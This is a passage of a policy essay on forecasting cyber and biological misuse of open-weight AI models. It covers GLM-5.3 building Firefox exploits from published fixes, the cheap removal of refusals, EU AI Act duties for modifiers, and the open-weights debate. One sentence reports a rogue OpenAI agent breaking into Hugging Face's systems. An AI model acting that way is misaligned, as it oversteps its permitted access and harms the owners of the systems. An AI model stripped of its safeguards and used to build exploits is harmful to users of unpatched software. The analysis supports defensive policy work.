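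Project Glasswing has provided the most time so far by giving selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview, 143 days before Z.ai published comparable weights. Fasano and colleagues report that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

But finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix, and publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw is. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, using GLM-5.3 and security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model built attacks that worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

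The Firefox research cost over $100,000, including preparation, and similar attacks on Chrome failed. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. These are reasons not to panic, but the experiment does mean that defenders should count the nine months in the worked example as ending when users have the new protection, not when an engineer finishes writing it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to go out, and doubt that weekly browser updates are fast enough.

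Z.ai's two-week delay gave defenders about a tenth as much time as Glasswing did. That is long enough for a couple of browser updates and some testing by the company's chosen security partners, but not for a hospital to replace its systems. The delay may matter more as a precedent. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen that, as far as Wagner knew, this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly justified delaying weights on safety grounds. Z.ai also said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users. It can enforce that on its own service, but not on a copy that somebody has downloaded. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their registration requirements permanently, which they can do because they never publish their models' weights.

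If a developer tests an edited version before release, it can still change its decision when the results are bad, whereas nobody can take the model back after publication. Testing does not by itself delay the end of the protection. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing. Casper and colleagues also suggest staged release, in which a developer offers partial access first, watches for unexpected uses and then decides whether to release the weights. Özcan and colleagues want shared standards that get stricter as models become more capable, and think developers might eventually give some weights only to verified users. A shared standard would probably achieve more than any single company's test, because one developer's restraint helps only until another publishes an equally capable model.

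Hosting platforms can make models harder to find, but deletion rarely gets rid of them. After Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face removed some tools of this kind after press investigations, but Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found in June 2026 that many others remained and most of the uploaders it had identified seemed to have kept their accounts. Removal might delay a novice by a few weeks and a professional hardly at all, but nobody has measured either delay.

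Checks outside AI still work no matter which model a wrongdoer has. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Toner recommends more of this screening, as do Özcan and colleagues. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* points out that nuclear controls, despite their enormous cost, were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Model weights have no such physical bottleneck, but some materials for a biological weapon do, which is part of the case for screening DNA orders.

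Screening can also push back the forecast date. In the invented example that introduced uplift, a person succeeded 5 percent of the time with textbooks and a search engine, and 19 percent with the latest unguarded model. If screening stopped half of the attempts that would have succeeded, those rates would fall to 2.5 and 9.5 percent, and the uplift from 14 points to 7. A forecaster who considers the protection lapsed at 10 points of uplift would then expect the lapse later, even though the models hadn't changed. Getting most DNA suppliers in most countries to screen properly would probably take years, so this work has to begin long before there are clear signs that the protection is ending.

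### Who answers for a modified model

Breaking into a computer is the same crime whoever edited the model that helped, but it is less clear who is responsible for the edited model. The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, and the European Commission (2025) published guidelines on who counts as one. Providers of the most advanced models, which the law treats as carrying systemic risk, have to assess and reduce that risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* explains that the exemptions for open-source models don't cover these models. Publishing the weights therefore doesn't free a developer from the extra duties.

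Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If so, the original developer and the modifier may both have duties, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. When a modifier can't know the original figure, the guidelines instead use a third of a fixed threshold, which is 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk.

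Removing refusals takes far less than that. Vonk estimated the cost for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200, which at typical rental prices buys very roughly 10^21 operations. That is less than 1/3,000 of the amount needed to pass the test.

The rule has a good reason behind it, because many European businesses adapt existing models to their own needs. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that a small modification shouldn't leave them "unduly burdened". But the same rule lets somebody remove every refusal from a model without taking on a provider's obligations. A regulator could argue that removing refusals significantly changes the systemic risk, however little computing it took. That seems a fair reading, because CMS's *General-purpose AI models* describes the computing figure as an indicative rule of thumb and significant change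 as the core test. Even so, a forecaster shouldn't assume that the rule will slow the supply of copies without safeguards.

### The dispute over open weights

Fasano and colleagues, at Anthropic, judge that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase what malicious hackers can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit from the model too. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch with a blog post, "The defender's window". He expected open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and wrote that organisations would have to improve their security "with unprecedented speed" (quoted in McKay, 2026, *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI*).

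Z.ai replies that open-source developers and small security teams need strong defensive tools too, and shouldn't depend on a few closed providers. It announced a programme to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. Hugging Face's experience supports its argument. The company said it had used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July, when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems.

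Other supporters of open models care more about concentrated power than about hacking. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute says the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). The same article contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who wants more caution. All of these companies have money at stake, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't make the claims false. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to closed models, Z.ai competes with them, and Nvidia has bought Hugging Face and sells the chips that open and closed models run on.

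People whose work contributes to removing refusals don't agree either. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing them, calls refusals "censorship" and told Stokel-Walker that taking them out just "turns a model into an answering machine". Abliteration builds on research by Andrew Arditi, who said "I honestly feel a bit torn".

Some of this dispute is about facts that a forecast could settle. Lambert (2026) says in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that those who warn about open weights have effectively made "a falsifiable prediction" of unprecedented harm. Earlier in October he had written that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview had leaked in April. By 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerabilities that some people called Black October, he largely stood by this, but nervously, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word.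 He also quotes an opposing view from the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who said in April that such a leak to criminals or hostile states "would be an actual disaster".

Nobody can score forecasts as vague as "fine" and "disaster" against each other. If both sides gave a probability that, say, attackers using an open-weight model will cause a billion dollars of damage in a single attack by the end of 2027, they could later see whose forecast was closer. Forecasts of the lag would also help to settle whether a two-week delay is useful or only token.

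It would be harder to settle whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. A forecast of when the protection ends covers only the attackers' side, and Ament and colleagues make no claim about the overall balance. Settling the question would also require a forecast of how quickly defenders find flaws and get fixes to users.

People also disagree less about delay than the argument suggests. Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and says governments should concentrate on security. Toner finds that when she presses people who call for nonproliferation, many only want to delay open releases by a year or two, which is close to her own view. With a good estimate of how long each defence takes, people could debate whether a particular ability calls for a delay of six months or two years.

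A forecast can't show whether refusals are censorship, or how much misuse is worth accepting to keep a few companies from controlling AI. Two people could agree on a 10 percent chance of a serious attack and still disagree about publishing the weights. But a forecast can help them estimate how much is at stake in that choice. Weidmann's position carries very little risk while unguarded models are too weak to help someone cause a particular harm, and the risk grows with each release that brings the end of that protection closer.
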